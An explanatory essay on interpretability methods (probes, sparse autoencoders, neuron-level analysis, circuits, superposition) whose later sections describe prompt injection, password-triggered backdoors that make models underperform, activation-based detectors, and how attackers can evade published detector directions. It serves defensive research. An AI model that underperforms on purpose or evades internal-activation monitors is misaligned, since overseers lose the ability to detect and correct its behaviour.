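The quickest way to inspect an embedding is to list its nearest neighbours. If the ten pictures closest to a photograph of Oscar the dog all show Oscar, a search system that uses this model will return Oscar too. But the list doesn't show which shared property made the model place the pictures close together. If Oscar's owner took all ten in the same garden, the model may have matched the garden instead of the dog. Testing the model on pictures of another dog in that garden would show which it matched.

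Researchers also draw embeddings as points on a flat map, which has to distort the distances between them. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. A ten-category classifier that has reached full neural collapse has ten equally spaced centroids, so any flat map shows some categories closer together than others when they are not. Because a cluster on a map may come from this distortion, it is worth checking against the original distances.

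### Probes

A probe needs labelled examples. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest kind, which averages the vectors a model produces for many texts about cats and uses the result as the direction for "cat". If a probe is accurate on new examples, the vectors contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or that the probe has found the property itself. For example, if a company trains a probe to recognise an employee whose photographs all come from the Lisbon office, the probe may learn to recognise the office instead.

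A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The network described earlier stores two rare features in one number, which the first raises by 1 and the second lowers by 1. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe can account for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A rule that treats positive and negative numbers separately accounts for 99% of the variance if each feature occurs in 1% of inputs. An operator therefore can't use a failed linear probe to prove that stored embeddings contain no diagnoses.

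### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list from unlabelled vectors, by rewriting each vector h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The vector b and the directions d₁ to d_M are the same for every input. There are far more directions than dimensions, but only a few of the numbers f₁ to f_M are nonzero for any one input. Researchers look at the texts where a feature's value is highest and try to describe what those texts have in common. A feature with high values for both "Babe Ruth" and his nickname, "the Bambino", would suggest that the model represents the man and not just the spelling of his name.

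A good result shows that a few directions can rebuild the vectors and that people can describe when each direction is active, but not that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

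In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. One likely reason is that even a random network gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn an easily described feature, such as one for "Tuesday". In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance.

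Another measurement did separate the networks. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of a feature's responses across tokens is 0 bits if it responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay lower in random networks. A random network may well have a feature for the token "Ruth", so a feature that responds to the baseball player under several names and descriptions is much better evidence of learning than one that responds only to that token.

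Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every autoencoder with one trained on a network with random weights. The autoencoder's own training needs a similar check, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Changing a vector and watching the output

An intervention tests whether the model uses a direction. If removing the direction for "baseball" makes the model fail questions about Babe Ruth's sport but not about his birthplace, the model was probably using that direction to answer. Adding a direction instead tests whether it is enough to change the answer.

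Adding a large vector along a feature's direction can change a model's answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the directions for two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Adding 10 units along the first also raises the reading of the second by 2. If the second feature changes the answer, the experimenter will mistakenly credit the first. Researchers can guard against this by adding equally large vectors along other directions and by checking outputs that should stay the same. Removing a feature can also mislead, because a model may store the same fact in several places and still answer correctly when one copy is gone.

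### How many neurons have one job

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons as well as attention. A neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the current vector, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number. Researchers can read a neuron without a second network, but by 2023 most had given up on this approach. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, mainly because many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. Superposition was the leading explanation, and autoencoders were meant to separate the mixture.

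In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

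The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata attributes most other mixed responses to neurons that come to detect related things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

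One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people and objects associated with him. Whether such a neuron represents an individual or a broader subject therefore depends on where we draw the line between strong and weak responses, much as whether two faces count as the same person depends on the match threshold.

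Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, but thinks the question of why things share a neuron is more important.

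The standard matters because almost any two things have something in common, so an auditor who expects a good explanation may find one even for a random mixture. One could test this by combining the examples from two unrelated neurons, hiding the combined set among sets from single neurons, and counting how often auditors report a single function for it.

As thezvi points out, the 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, though some reports compare the two. The 1.7% came from weaker tools and a much older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error is only about four points, so most of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different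 standard, or both.

### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron is more credible if it predicts the neuron's behaviour than if it merely sounds right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

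Random text is an easy comparison because most of it, such as a passage about gardening, is unlikely to activate the *Titanic* neuron, whereas a passage about the *Lusitania* might. As with morphs, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. If the neuron fires in one passage in 100, only 16% of the passages flagged by a judge with 95% accuracy will actually activate it.

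Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. This supports concentrating on strong activations, but the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and an attacker might use an input where the weak ones matter. For a similar reason, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has never seen.

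The simplest tool for reading what a vector contributes to the output is the logit lens, explained in Hugging Face's *J-Space*. It compares a vector from the middle of the network with the class directions of all the tokens to find the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a related tool, the J-lens, to look at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

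That is a weaker claim than saying a neuron has one function, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. The paper's own example shows why this matters for identity. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is easy to read, but it represents a name that two different things share. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention "John".

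Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. If so, no single neuron holds the fact, but a person could still work out how the model recalls it.

### Small groups of neurons

Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that explaining neurons one by one can't guarantee a complete understanding, because neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous only when it fires together with one for socks.

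Researchers study combinations by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". They scored each circuit in two ways. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log-odds. Then

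faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every neuron under study is fixed at its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves no useful part of the network. Suppose the preference for "are" is 4 in the full model and 0 with "nothing". If it is 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the rest of the network alone, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1.

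A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect score. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies partly because those studies measured each block's combined output, which required circuits about 100 times as large as those found using the individual activations inside the block.

The neurons inside the block also form a natural set of coordinates, which the vectors that pass between layers lack. We can rotate those vectors and adjust the weights to compensate without changing what the network calculates, so their separate coordinates have no special meaning. Inside the block, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so most rotations there would change the calculation.

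In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. That change is stronger evidence of what the neurons do than a list of texts that make them fire. But the verb task uses short sentences built from templates, and a complete circuit for verbs doesn't show how the model identifies people.

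### Readable neurons can still interfere

Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons wouldn't remove interference, because interference depends on the angles between feature directions, not on whether those directions line up with neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron responds to both features. The neurons are now polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

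Conversely, neurons that each have one job can still have overlapping output vectors. Suppose three such neurons have unit-length output vectors that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so a later layer that reads one also picks up the others. Language models also have more neurons per layer than dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's 14,336 neurons write into vectors of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Overlap does less harm when the neurons that share directions have related jobs.

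Cammarata offers a reason to expect less overlap inside networks. In retrained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to 300 times, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They did not pack unrelated things together. A network that represents fewer features needs fewer directions, so those directions have less need to overlap.

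A classifier can't reduce its number of categories in this way, because the task fixes it. Shi and colleagues review a lower limit on the overlap. If K directions of length 1 share d dimensions, and K is larger than d, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least

K(K − d) / d

ResNet-18 has 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions. With each direction scaled to unit length, the squared dot products over all 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes add up to at least 953. At that minimum, a typical dot product is only about 0.03, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. Each pair overlaps very little, but if the directions are evenly spread, each class's squared overlaps with the other 999 add up to 0.95.

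In a linear network like the five-class example, this total determines how far an attacker can move the reading for one class without changing the evidence for that class. If the attacker changes the evidence for the other classes by a total length of ε, the reading can move by as much as √0.95 × ε, or about 0.97ε. Changing the class's own evidence by ε would move the reading by ε, so the indirect route is almost as effective. Real image classifiers have many nonlinear layers before the embedding, so the calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure their vulnerability.

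### A common signature of two attacks

If attacks left a recognisable mark on a model's internal vectors, a defender might not need to understand every neuron. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mark in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The main attack was indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. For the second attack, a backdoor, they fine-tuned only two of the models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B, to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password.

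Their method, persistent homology, describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. It connects any two points that are no farther apart than a distance ε, and records when pieces join and when loops appear and disappear as ε grows. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate pieces when ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the sides connect, leaving one piece with a loop around the hole in the middle. At ε ≈ 1.41, the diagonals connect and fill the hole.

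Here, each point was a model's vector for the last token of a prompt. In all six models, the points from prompts with injected instructions were more spread out than those from clean prompts, so their pieces joined later. They also usually formed fewer, longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, because the shape becomes simpler even though the points move apart. They report the same signature in the backdoored models. However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter model, and two other models reversed part of the pattern in a late layer.

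A classifier that used these measurements separated clean from poisoned prompts perfectly, but it classified sets of 4,096 prompts of one kind, which are much easier to classify than single prompts. Suppose some measurement is higher on average for poisoned prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation. Classifying by that measurement alone would be correct only 52% of the time for a single prompt, but more than 99.9% of the time for the average over 4,096 prompts.

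The training and test sets must also have shared many prompts, because the researchers drew 64 clean sets, or about 262,000 vectors, from a collection of some 62,000 prompts that included the poisoned ones. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar prompts.

For single prompts, ordinary linear classifiers already did well. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned vectors, one reached 99.5% accuracy in the first layer and 100% in each of four later layers. Fay and colleagues present their method as a way to describe how the two kinds of prompt differ, and don't claim that it is needed for detection. The first-layer result is a reason for caution, because the model has done very little processing by then and the classifier may be detecting vocabulary or format instead of an attempt to take control.

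### From a signature to a detector

A dependable detector has to judge one prompt at a time. A second method from Fay and colleagues could help, because it compares each neuron's activation in one layer with its activation in the next, which gives a shape for a single prompt. In Mistral 7B, clean and poisoned prompts began to differ markedly around the twelfth layer. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so the next step would be to measure how often the method is wrong about individual prompts.

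The comparison should include harmless documents that contain instructions, such as recipes and software manuals. If these produce the same signature, the detector is responding to instructions in general. The test should also include kinds of attack that weren't used to choose the measurements or the threshold. Fay and colleagues report that the signature persisted in a collection of attacks designed to evade a different detector. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the signature would persist if attackers knew about this detector.

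A test also needs enough clean prompts to measure a low false alarm rate. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, a detector needs a false alarm rate of about 0.01% to raise only one false alarm for each real attack. The linear classifiers were tested on only about 300 clean prompts. Even if none of those caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

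Detectors built from individual neurons need no labels, but they are less accurate so far. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally identified harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons may be more useful for inspecting altered models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into the model. Unlike the rank check for face models, this comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original.

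Developers have a growing need for such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to uses that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their output. Monitoring their internal vectors could partly make up for this.

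The same knowledge can help attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes maps of what the neurons in an image classifier represent together. One map showed that the classifier associated noodles with woks, and adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled it 45% of the time. Other attacks people designed from the maps worked up to 93% of the time. Anyone with a model's weights can also steer its behaviour through its neurons, which worked about as well as trained methods in Shone and Dunlap's tests. If a detector relies on a published direction, attackers can look for harmful inputs that barely shift the model's activations along it.

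Attackers who have the weights can calculate effective changes from the gradient without understanding what any direction means, so interpretability adds less for them than for defenders, who can't learn from a gradient why a model made a mistake. The noodle association is an exception, because once the map has revealed it, anyone can exploit it with an ordinary picture and no access to the model.
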